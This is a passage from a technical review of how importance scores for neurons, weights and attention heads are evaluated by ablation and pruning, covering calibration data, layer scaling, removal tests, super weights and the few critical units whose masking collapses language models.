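Leaving an ability out of the inputs can greatly reduce the model's score on it. When Xu and colleagues dropped code from the even mix, the code score fell from 52.3 to 19.9, and dropping mathematics lowered the mathematics score from 37.8 to 18.6. They did not test languages other than English or safety-related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, so a mix that looks balanced on their four abilities could still harm either of these without their tests showing it.

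Using several corpora to find the neurons that drift has the same limit. A neuron that is inactive on both WikiText2 and PTB can rank near the bottom on both, so it has almost no drift and seems safe to treat as unimportant. Ai and colleagues select batches by how well the pruned model matches the original, but this selection depends on what the held-out text contains.

A score that uses no data can't change with the inputs, but it performs much worse. At 60% sparsity, removing the smallest weights left LLaMA with an average score of 9.5 across the four abilities Xu and colleagues tested, while Wanda's lowest average with any calibration set in their main comparison was 34.0.

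Using more calibration text improves estimates only for text of the same kind. If a neuron outputs 0 on all 262,144 tokens of a calibration set, we can be about 95% confident that it fires on fewer than 1 in 87,000 tokens of that kind, assuming the tokens are independent, but it could fire at any rate on other text. Its activation-based score will be 0 whether it is dead or essential to a task that the calibration set leaves out.

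## How well rankings predict damage

A repeatable ranking can still be wrong about which units matter to a model's performance. The only way to check is to remove units and measure the damage. Researchers remove them one at a time or in large groups, and a ranking that predicts the damage accurately in one test may not do so in the other.

### The two tests

In a correlation test, researchers ablate each unit alone and compute the rank correlation between the importance scores and the measured damage. This takes at least one run per unit, so it is practical only for small networks or samples of units.

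A removal test takes far fewer runs. Researchers delete the lowest-ranked units, perhaps 30% of them, and measure the loss. They then restore the model, delete the same number of highest-ranked units, and compare the two losses. If the ranking is good, the loss rises only a little after the first deletion and a lot after the second.

Rank correlation with damage can be a poor measure of how well a score identifies which neurons to delete. A score could rank 1,000 neurons perfectly except for putting the most important one last. Every other neuron would be one place too high, so the correlation would be 0.994, but deleting the bottom 1% would remove the most important neuron. Another score might put the ten most important neurons in the top ten places and order the rest at random. Its correlation would be about 0.03, yet if the other 990 neurons have tiny effects, it would still be a good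 guide to which neurons to keep.

Noise in the measured damage also lowers the correlation. Mishra's single-neuron measurements had a split-half agreement of 0.059. Even a score that gave every neuron's true importance would have a correlation of only about 0.33 with those measurements, so a low correlation doesn't always mean the score is bad.

### Layers, retraining and unfamiliar states

Mixing units from different layers can make a score look worse or better at predicting damage than it is within each layer. Suppose three neurons in one layer have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and damage of 5, 6 and 7, while three in the next layer have scores of 6, 7 and 8 and damage of 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation between score and damage is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six neurons.

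When a removal test ranks all of a model's units together, the ranking also determines how many units each layer loses. A score could do well just because it leads to fewer removals in fragile layers, even if its rankings within each layer were no better than random.

Retraining after the removal, as in NVIDIA's pruning, makes the differences between rankings harder to see. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared six importance scores by using each to cut the computation of ResNet-50, an image classifier, roughly in half. After retraining, accuracy ranged only from 74.9% to 75.6%. One of the six, EigenDamage, had almost no correlation with measured damage within the layers of a smaller network (0.02 and 0.06 on two datasets), yet its accuracy on ResNet-50 was within 0.4 points of the best.

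Li and Janson's distinction between lost information and spoofing matters here too, because removing a unit can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *Shannon observables* makes a similar separation exact for a network that predicts classes:

rise in loss = information that only this neuron carried + extra mismatch in the later layers

The first term is the damage that would remain if the later layers could adapt perfectly, and the second is the extra damage that occurs because they can't. An engineer who prunes without retraining cares about the sum, but a researcher who wants to know what information a neuron carries cares only about the first term.

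Later layers can learn to compensate for a missing neuron. The same paper trained some small digit classifiers with one random neuron in a layer silenced on every forward pass. Removing a neuron from that layer afterwards lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in ordinary networks. This training also spread information more evenly across neurons, so compensation by later layers probably explains only part of the smaller drop.

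Eswar and colleagues argue that a removal test largely avoids this problem, because both cuts delete the same number of units and the general disruption cancels out. That seems only partly right. Deleting equal numbers of units doesn't cause equal disruption, and a score such as mean activation ranks units by how much output is lost when they are deleted.

### Correlations that depend on scaling

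In papers from 2016 and 2019, Molchanov and colleagues treated pruning as a problem of estimating importance. The 2016 score, often called the Taylor score, uses the slope of the loss to estimate how much damage removing a unit would do. To compare units across layers, they assumed that all layers were equally important and rescaled the scores to match. According to Sun, Fang and colleagues, this approach worked poorly in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back in later.

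Sun, Fang and colleagues tested how much the scaling matters. They silenced output channels one at a time in the early layers of ResNet-32, another image classifier, and recorded the change in loss. The table gives the rank correlation between each of three scores and this change on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. The last column is for their own score, which uses gradients and curvature.

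| How the scores were combined | Weight size | Taylor | *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, unscaled | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.44 |
| All layers, scaled by each layer's maximum | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| All layers, standardised | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| All layers, scaled by each layer's norm | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Each layer separately, averaged | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

These scalings change how units rank against those in other layers but not their order within a layer, yet the correlation for weight size moves from −0.25 to 0.43. A paper that reported only one of these rows could make weight size look like a decent score or like one worse than a random ranking.

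The new score is the least sensitive to scaling, but it isn't always the best. On CIFAR-100, Optimal Brain Damage, the classic curvature score, reached 0.54 when scaled by each layer's norm. On the easier CIFAR-10, standardised Taylor scores reached 0.44, against 0.38 for the new score. Even 0.54 leaves most of the variation in damage unexplained. Someone without the compute to measure damage has no obvious way to know which scaling will work on a new network.

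Scores that use gradients can also fail where weight size, the simplest score, works well. When Sun, Fang and colleagues pruned single weights from ResNet-20, removing the 10% with the lowest Taylor scores cut accuracy from 91% to 11%, about chance level. Removing the smallest 10% left accuracy at 90.7%, and removing the smallest 80% left it at 85.0%. They also found that some weights had a gradient of zero, which is weak evidence about whether the network needs them. They therefore added weight size to their own score for single weights.

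### Are selective neurons the important ones?

A class-selective neuron responds much more strongly to one class of images, such as dogs, than to others. Such neurons are easy to interpret, but the network may not depend on them more than on other neurons. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found little correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the drop in accuracy when they ablated it. They also suggested that highly selective neurons might harm performance on new images. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe several replies and add their own.

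Zhou and colleagues agreed that ablating a selective neuron has little effect on overall accuracy, but when they measured the effect on the neuron's own class, they found that it can be large. Ablating the ten neurons most informative about a class in one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, lowered the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average. Most of this damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. In a network that distinguishes 100 equally common classes, losing all ability to recognize one lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

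Amjad and colleagues compared ranking neurons across both hidden layers with ranking them within each layer. They trained 50 networks for each setting on images of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and removed more and more neurons in order of their scores. When they ranked both layers together, removing the neurons with the least information about the digit did more harm than removing neurons at random. But when they ranked each layer separately, more selective or more informative neurons tended to matter more, at least in networks with ReLU neurons.

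This happens because selectivity tends to rise from layer to layer, so a ranking that combines all layers starts by removing the neurons in the first hidden layer, which the rest of the network depends on. The six neurons in the earlier example show the same pattern, known as Simpson's paradox. Both results can therefore be right, since selectivity may be a reasonable guide to which neurons to keep within a layer but a bad guide to which layers to cut.

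### 150 removals in small digit classifiers

*Shannon observables* reports correlations for each layer separately, which avoids the scaling problem. The paper uses ten trained copies of its small digit classifier, each with three layers of five neurons, giving 150 neurons to remove. The table gives the rank correlations with the drop in accuracy on new digits.

| Score | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
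|---|---|---|---|
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Spread of activations | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Taylor score | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Vulnerability (the paper's own score) | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

With 50 neurons per layer, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction. The correlations for both activation statistics change sign between layers, so they give no consistent signal here. The paper attributes this to the type of neuron, which uses an S-shaped function and spends most of its time near the upper or lower limit, so nearly all activations are large in magnitude. Neurons in language models behave differently, so this is fairly weak evidence against activation statistics in general.

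The vulnerability score measures how much of a layer's information about the digit only one neuron carries:

vᵢ = I(Xᵢ; Y | all other neurons in the layer) / I(all neurons in the layer; Y)

Here Xᵢ is the neuron's activation, Y is the correct digit, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Computing the score requires only recorded activations and the correct digits. Across all 150 neurons, its correlation with damage was 0.72, which is high for a score computed without removing any neurons.

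The measure seems to work only for very narrow layers. The paper rounds each activation to one of eight levels, so five neurons have 32,768 possible combinations, a manageable number with 60,000 training images. A hundred neurons have about 10⁹⁰, so nearly every image produces its own combination. Hiding one neuron then rarely makes two images' combinations match, and no neuron appears to carry unique information. In the paper's larger network, which reconstructs photographs of faces and has up to 2,048 activations in a layer, total vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error, so the measure could not rank the neurons.

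Removing a neuron with a score of zero can still cause damage. The score means that the neuron's information is still present in the other neurons, but later layers may not be able to use it in that form.

### Large weights

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* tests the oldest proxy score, size, on single weights, which it calls "weight-level neurons". It zeroes each weight in turn and compares a ranking by lost accuracy with a ranking by size. Even in the best case, only slightly more than a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that reduced accuracy most when zeroed, compared with about a tenth if the rankings were unrelated.

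This result is limited evidence against weight size as a score, because accuracy is a coarse measure of damage. The test set has 6,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of 0.017 percentage points. In a network with millions of weights, most probably change no answers individually. Those weights tie for last place and are ordered arbitrarily, which moves the overlap towards 10% however good the size ranking is. According to the study, its damage ranking is less reliable for the larger networks. Measuring the loss instead of accuracy would break most of these ties.

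Changing many weights at once gave a much clearer result. The study split the size ranking into tenths and added the same small constant to every weight in one tenth at a time. Changing the largest weights lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth and 1.3 for the smallest weights. Multiplying the weights instead made the largest tenth look even more important, but the addition test is fairer because multiplication changes large weights by larger amounts.

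The third experiment zeroed one tenth of the weights at a time and retrained the rest for 20 passes over the data. Two ResNet models stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing, after losing their largest weights, but recovered from losing any other tenth. Accuracy after retraining therefore distinguishes the largest weights from the rest but can't rank the other nine tenths.

The failure to recover is surprising, since 90% of the weights remained. The study suggests that lost capacity may be part of the reason, but LeNet, a much smaller network, stayed above chance after the same treatment. It seems more likely that the damaged ResNets had trouble starting to learn again. If so, the result depends partly on the retraining recipe, as well as on how much the trained network relied on those weights.

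### Removing the bottom and top of a language model's ranking

Eswar and colleagues ran removal tests on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They computed scores on 128 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each, then put every row of the attention and feed-forward matrices into a single ranking. They zeroed rows from one end of the ranking in steps of 5%, up to 90% of the rows, and measured perplexity on 256 other passages at each step, without retraining.

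Three of the scores need no gradients: mean weight size over a row, mean activation, and row-summed Wanda, which is the sum of a row's Wanda scores.

The two gradient-based methods used for comparison are integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an all-zero baseline to the real input. LRP works backwards through the model and divides the credit for its output among the units. A combined score averages the ranks from both methods.

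The table shows results for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6 and averages 67.1% on eight multiple-choice and language tests.

| Score | Agreement between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Test average, lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% |
| Weight size | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8% |
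| Row-summed Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 38.3% |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 39.2% |

Row-summed Wanda, like mean activation, gives highly repeatable rankings that poorly predict which neurons the model can do without. Perplexity after pruning worsened with more calibration text, rising from about 197,000 with 8 samples to 360,000 with 128.

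The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Any perplexity above that is worse than uniform guessing, and the difference between 140,000 and a million is very little evidence of which score is better. The column for the highest 30% is also almost useless for comparing scores, because every removal in it, including the random one, destroyed the model.

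This also undermines the audit's summary measure, which is the perplexity after removing the top minus the perplexity after removing the bottom. The gap is 790,875 for mean activation and 1.4 million for integrated gradients. The two gaps differ by less than a factor of two, even though removing one ranking's bottom 30% wrecks the model and removing the other's leaves it badly damaged but still able to predict some text. The bottom column alone is much more informative.

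Removal guided by LRP gives a perplexity of 830, nearly a thousand times lower than random removal, but a slightly lower average score on the language and multiple-choice tests. With integrated gradients, the model kept some ability but still lost most of its lead over random removal.

Random removal is so destructive partly because each feed-forward neuron in these models has two rows of incoming weights and multiplies their outputs together, so zeroing either row silences the neuron. Removing 30% of rows at random therefore silences about 51% of the neurons (1 − 0.7²). Removing the same number of rows does much less damage if the ranking puts both rows of the same neuron among those to remove.

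Results are easier to interpret when fewer rows are removed, and the gradient-free scores still do badly. With 5% of LLaMA's rows removed, perplexity was 13.3 for integrated gradients, 4,175 for mean activation and about 77,800 for row-summed Wanda. Random removal gave 5,647 in one set of runs and 101 in another, although a random ranking has no real top or bottom. At 5% removal, the outcome seems to depend heavily on whether a few crucial rows happen to be among those removed.

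The pattern at 30% held in all five models. Perplexity ranged from 98 to 993 for integrated gradients and from about 66,000 to 188 million for mean activation.

Gemma-3-12B is an exception when fewer rows are removed. Removing its lowest 10% of rows by mean activation or row-summed Wanda left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. At 15%, the two simple scores also failed on this model, with perplexities of 680 and about 15,100.

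The complete lack of change suggests that these rows took no part in processing the text. The audit lists 499 weight matrices for Gemma across 38 blocks. The other four models have exactly seven matrices per block, which would give Gemma only 266. Gemma also accepts images, so the ranking may have included parts of the model that text never reaches. Any score based on activations would find those parts easily.

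### How much of the gap is about layers

Ranking by mean activation or row-summed Wanda meant comparing rows from every matrix in the model on one scale. This is difficult because a query row in an attention layer and an output row in a feed-forward block can have very different typical sizes for reasons unrelated to importance.

Wanda was designed to compare weights within a neuron, but the audit uses row totals, which rescaling can change at will. Wanda does much better on the same model when used as designed. When Xu and colleagues used it to remove 40% of the model's individual weights, the model kept more than four-fifths of its average score across four abilities. The comparison isn't exact, because removing individual weights is less damaging than removing whole rows, but the audit's 360,083 is a result for ranking by row totals, which is a different method.

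Eswar and colleagues did run a control that shows how much the layers matter. It removes the same number of rows from each layer as a given method does, but chooses the rows at random. (The audit counts each weight matrix as a layer.)

| Rows removed (30% of the total) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from anywhere | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
| Random rows, with LRP's number per layer | 459 | 649 |
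| LRP's own rows | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, with integrated gradients' number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Integrated gradients' own rows | 97.8 | 229 |

LRP does worse than its own control on both models. It beats random removal because of how many rows it takes from each layer, but its choices within layers are slightly worse than chance. Eswar and colleagues conclude that gradient-based scores reliably identify the rows a model can do without, which seems too strong a claim for LRP.

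Integrated gradients does choose rows well within layers, with a perplexity 13 times lower than its control on LLaMA and 14 times lower on Qwen. But most of its advantage over random removal also comes from how many rows it takes from each layer. On LLaMA, the loss is 13.5 for random rows, 7.2 for the control and 4.6 for the method's own rows, so the number taken from each layer accounts for about 70% of the improvement. On Qwen, it accounts for about 74%.

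The audit lacks an experiment that removes as many rows from each layer as integrated gradients did, but chooses them by mean activation. If the resulting perplexity on LLaMA were well below 1,301, mean activation would be a useful score with a scaling problem across layers. If it were higher, the score would be misleading even within layers. The audit's results don't show which is true, and most practical uses of mean activation depend on the answer. NVIDIA's pruning, for example, uses activation scores only to order neurons within a layer.

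The audit is therefore strong evidence against pooling raw activation scores across a whole model, but much weaker evidence against using them within a layer when an engineer has already decided how much to cut from it.

### Agreement between methods

Measuring damage takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes check a ranking against other rankings instead. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues did this for six methods that find neurons linked to a linguistic concept, such as nouns, in three older 12-layer language models. They hypothesized that neurons found by many methods are more informative.

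The usual check trains a small classifier to detect the concept from the chosen neurons. An alternative is needed because randomly chosen neurons score almost as well, so the check can't be used to tell good rankings apart. In the model BERT, 100 random neurons reached 92% accuracy on parts of speech, while neurons chosen by four ranking methods reached 95% to 98%.

Fan and colleagues report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but the average across all methods was much lower. For BERT, each method's average overlap with the others ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, where overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that either method picked. An overlap of 0.27 means that two lists of equal length share about 43% of their neurons, compared with 4% for random lists. These rankings also show only which neurons respond to a concept, and a neuron can respond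 to nouns without being necessary to the model.

In the audit, the three simple scores also agreed misleadingly beyond the attention layers. Across all of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows, mean activation and row-summed Wanda had a rank correlation of 0.88, and both had correlations above 0.7 with weight size. LRP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.65 with each other and negative correlations, as low as −0.58, with all three simple scores. Following the majority of these five methods would therefore have favoured the simple scores, whose rankings severely damaged the model.

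The three simple scores agree because large weights and large inputs tend to produce large outputs. They therefore rank the same rows highly and share the same errors when used to compare layers. Agreement would be more persuasive between methods with little in common, such as a score computed from weights and one based on random removals.

Agreement between two rankings is more informative when at least one is known to predict damage. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.88 can both be unrelated to damage. But if tests show that one has a correlation of 0.9 with damage, the other's correlation with damage must be at least 0.58.

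When Eswar and colleagues removed only the LLaMA rows that both LRP and integrated gradients placed in their bottom 30%, perplexity rose from 10.6 to just 10.7. Judging by how much the two lists overlap, these shared rows are only about 20% of the model's rows. Removing 20% by integrated gradients alone gave a perplexity of 39.0, so agreement between these two methods probably does help. Comparing 10.7 with the 97.8 for a full 30% cut exaggerates the benefit, because that cut removes more rows.

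## The few units with very large effects and the many with almost none

A ranking can correctly identify the most and least important units even if it is unreliable in the middle, where neighbouring units differ by less than the measurement error. Many language models contain a few units whose removal does so much damage that even a crude score can identify them. Most neurons contribute almost nothing to the prediction of any given token, but which neurons these are changes from one token to the next.

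### One weight out of billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero makes the model output gibberish.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |

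Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so a ranking by size would not have put it first.

Super weights are outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons. Each neuron k adds hₖwₖⱼ to yⱼ, coordinate j of the feed-forward block's output, where hₖ is the neuron's activation and wₖⱼ is its weight to that coordinate.

Yu and colleagues use this to locate a super weight from forward passes alone:

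1. Run the model on one prompt, and record the largest neuron activation and the largest output coordinate in each layer.
2. Look for a layer where both are far larger than usual.
3. If neuron k and coordinate j have the spikes, the product hₖwₖⱼ probably accounts for nearly all of yⱼ, so wₖⱼ is the candidate.
4. Set wₖⱼ to zero and repeat until the spikes have mostly gone.

In Llama-7B, neuron 7003 and coordinate 3968 both spike in layer 2. Most of the models examined have no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions left its super weights in the same positions.

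The output spike persists through the later layers because each layer adds to the model's running state instead of replacing it. Removing the super weight shrank the spike by 75%. Restoring the spike by hand brought back only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways. Without the weight, the model shifts probability towards very common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

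### Replications and exceptions

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000 in OLMo-1B and from 9.5 to about 3,500 in Phi-3-mini. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, it became too large to compute.

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest outgoing weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. This mainly shows that weight size is a poor way to find super weights, although they conclude that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models. They did not look for activation spikes in those five models. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports collapse in versions of three of them after masking 4 to 11 units.

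Gemma-2 may be a real exception. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Llama models collapse when a few "massive weights" are set to zero, while Gemma-2 models lose almost no performance even when many are.

A spike can also be highly repeatable without being important. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried. The published list has only two super weights for that model. The researchers removed only those two, so the model's collapse doesn't show whether the other seven matter.

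Spikes are especially misleading in mixture-of-experts models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, applied the spike method to every expert in several such models. Every model produced candidates, but some of the spikes found with the original demonstration prompt vanished when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts. Removing the candidates left every model coherent except Qwen3-MoE, which has one super weight in each of three experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies the same three experts as critical. Wesel suggests that Qwen3-MoE's training lets its experts specialise more, but has not tested this.

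The effects vary as much in other kinds of model. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Removing the channel with the largest activations made LLaDA-8B repeat tokens endlessly, but doing the same to Llama-3.1-8B only slightly lowered its accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems. In *Mind the Spike* (2026), suppressing the spikes that images cause in vision-language models left behaviour nearly unchanged in eight of the ten models that had them.

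### Masking units until the model fails

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes an automatic search for critical units that needs only forward passes and one short text:

1. Run the model on the text and record every unit's activation.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the input tokens, run the model again, and record how far each activation moves. Do this 100 times.
3. Rank the units by their average movement.
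4. Mask the highest-ranked unit, then the top two, then the top three, until perplexity on the text is at least ten times its original value.

The noise goes into the input, so the score measures how strongly a unit reacts to a disturbed input, not how much the output depends on the unit. Only the masking in the fourth step tests that dependence.

In all 21 models tested, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the search reached its threshold after masking between 3 and 45 units. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of the models.

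| Model | Units masked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3,860,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1,580,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract attributes that figure to a 72-billion-parameter model. In the 72-billion-parameter model it rose about 2,200-fold, which is still a collapse. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B. When the paper raised the threshold from a tenfold to a hundredfold increase, masking 1,000 of that model's units was not enough to reach it.

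The paper calls these units neurons, but most of them seem to be output coordinates of feed-forward blocks. Masking one coordinate removes the contributions of all the block's neurons to it, and so removes the effect of thousands of weights. If those include a super weight, the two lines of research may partly describe the same thing. The paper argues that its finding differs because removing super weights only reduces accuracy, but Llama-7B also produced gibberish when Yu and colleagues removed a super weight from it.

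For comparison, the paper masked up to 1,000 randomly chosen units in three models of about 70 billion parameters. Perplexity, averaged over ten draws, rose only gradually. In another control, the paper masked 1,000 random units at the input side of the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.2-1B. Over 100 draws, perplexity rose from 17.9 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191, so a few draws must have done far more damage than the rest. The critical output coordinates are mostly in layers near the beginning and end of the model, so a closer control would draw random output coordinates from those same layers.

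There is fairly good evidence that one short text is enough to identify these units. The standard text had 30 tokens, yet the units identified with it also caused collapse on 1,000 other Wikipedia passages and on web text. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 16 texts of different kinds and in several languages all identified the same three units. In Llama-3.3-70B, texts of fewer than ten tokens identified between 10 and 39 units, while longer ones consistently identified seven. However, the checks on length and type of text each used only one model.

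The number of units masked before a model fails is an upper limit on the number needed, because a poor ranking puts harmless units ahead of critical ones. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a similar search on two models that describe images. In LLaVA-1.5, masking five neurons caused collapse for each of the ten kinds of object tested. In InstructBLIP, the number ranged from 1,200 for cars to 10,600 for trains.

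Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient. InstructBLIP's language model is a fine-tuned version of Llama, and fine-tuning seems to leave super weights in place. InstructBLIP may therefore have a few critical neurons that the gradient-based score ranked low. If so, the larger numbers would be due more to the score than to the model's robustness.

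### Why a small nudge misses them

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, masking the 1,000 units with the largest gradients did only limited damage. The paper attributes this to gradients being input-specific, but another of its experiments, which multiplied the activations of Llama-3.3-70B's seven critical units by various factors, suggests a simpler reason.

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
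| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Shrinking these units' activations by a fifth slightly lowered perplexity, so any score based on small changes would rate the units as harmless, even though removing them destroys the model's performance.

Reversing the sign of the activations does far less harm than zeroing them, so the model seems to depend more on their size than on their sign. One possible reason is the rescaling that also contributes to self-repair. A single huge value, positive or negative, keeps all the others small after rescaling, so removing it would amplify them.

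### Why a rough score is enough at the top

Removing Llama-7B's super weight raises the loss by ln(1,211/5.67), or about 5.4. By comparison, the earlier sample-size calculation assumed that two typical neurons differ by 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.05 from token to token.

With only 30 independent tokens, the standard error for a typical neuron would be 0.05/√30, or about 0.009. Among 250,880 neurons with no effect, the highest measured damage would then be around 0.04. An effect of 0.001 would be indistinguishable from this noise, but an effect of 5.4 would be more than a hundred times larger than that maximum.

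Critical units that back each other up can have much smaller effects on their own. Masking any one of Llama-3.2-1B's four critical units raises perplexity from 17.9 to between 18.1 and 18.5, a rise in loss of 0.01 to 0.03. That would be hard to detect with 30 tokens, but a larger sample would reveal it, because it is at least a hundred times the rounding noise that Mishra measured in a model of similar size.

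This argument applies directly to scores that measure damage. A proxy such as activation size can find critical units only if they are also extreme on the proxy, as they are in Llama-7B. Even then, harmless units can also have large activations. The practical solution is to shortlist candidates with the proxy, then remove them individually and in combination. Testing every combination of four candidates takes 15 altered runs per text, while removing every neuron in the model separately takes hundreds of thousands.

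A ranking can also be right at the top when the rest of it is nearly useless. Mishra's answer-based ranking of attention heads was a much worse guide to pruning than the reasoning-based one. In both models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, however, both rankings put the same head first, and it came first with all five calibration samples. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its answer-based score was 113 times the runner-up's. The answer-based order of the remaining heads was close to arbitrary.

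### One important head and three random ones

Mishra then removed only that top head and tested the models on 500 new school mathematics problems. To judge whether the damage was unusual, Mishra also removed three random heads from the early layers, one at a time. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without the top head | Points lost for each random head |
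|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.4% | 2.6% | −0.4, 3.2, −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.8% | 1.4% | 1.2, −1.8, 45.4 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, disabling the top head lowered the score by 67.4 points, but disabling just one of the three random heads lowered it by 45.4. The top head may therefore be one of many early heads that the model needs. Without the random heads for comparison, both results would have looked like proof that the ranking had found a uniquely important part of the model.

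Three random heads are far too few to estimate what share of the heads in the early layers are critical. If one of the three does severe damage, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 1% to 91%. Finding no critical heads in the smaller model is also weak evidence that it has none. If a tenth of its early heads were critical, three random draws would miss all of them 73% of the time, and 20 draws would miss them 12% of the time.

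Mishra draws no conclusion from the experiment and recommends comparing the top head with 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers. Mishra also points out that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability to reason or just fails to write a readable answer.

### Switching off nine-tenths of the activations

The interpretability company Goodfire has found that a model can do without most of its neurons at any one moment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and perplexity would go up by about 6%.

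The figure covers only the experts that the router selects, where Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%. They left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token. In a reply later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the share kept is about 18% when the shared expert is counted too. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

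The reply also extends the test to 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without separate experts), with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons must stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

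| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed can fall while the number rises because the larger models have so many more neurons. Gemma 3's total grows 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share needed falls by less than half. Larger models are therefore sparser by share but not by number. The number matters more to someone who hopes to understand a prediction by reading through the neurons behind it, and reading through 286,000 would take a long time.

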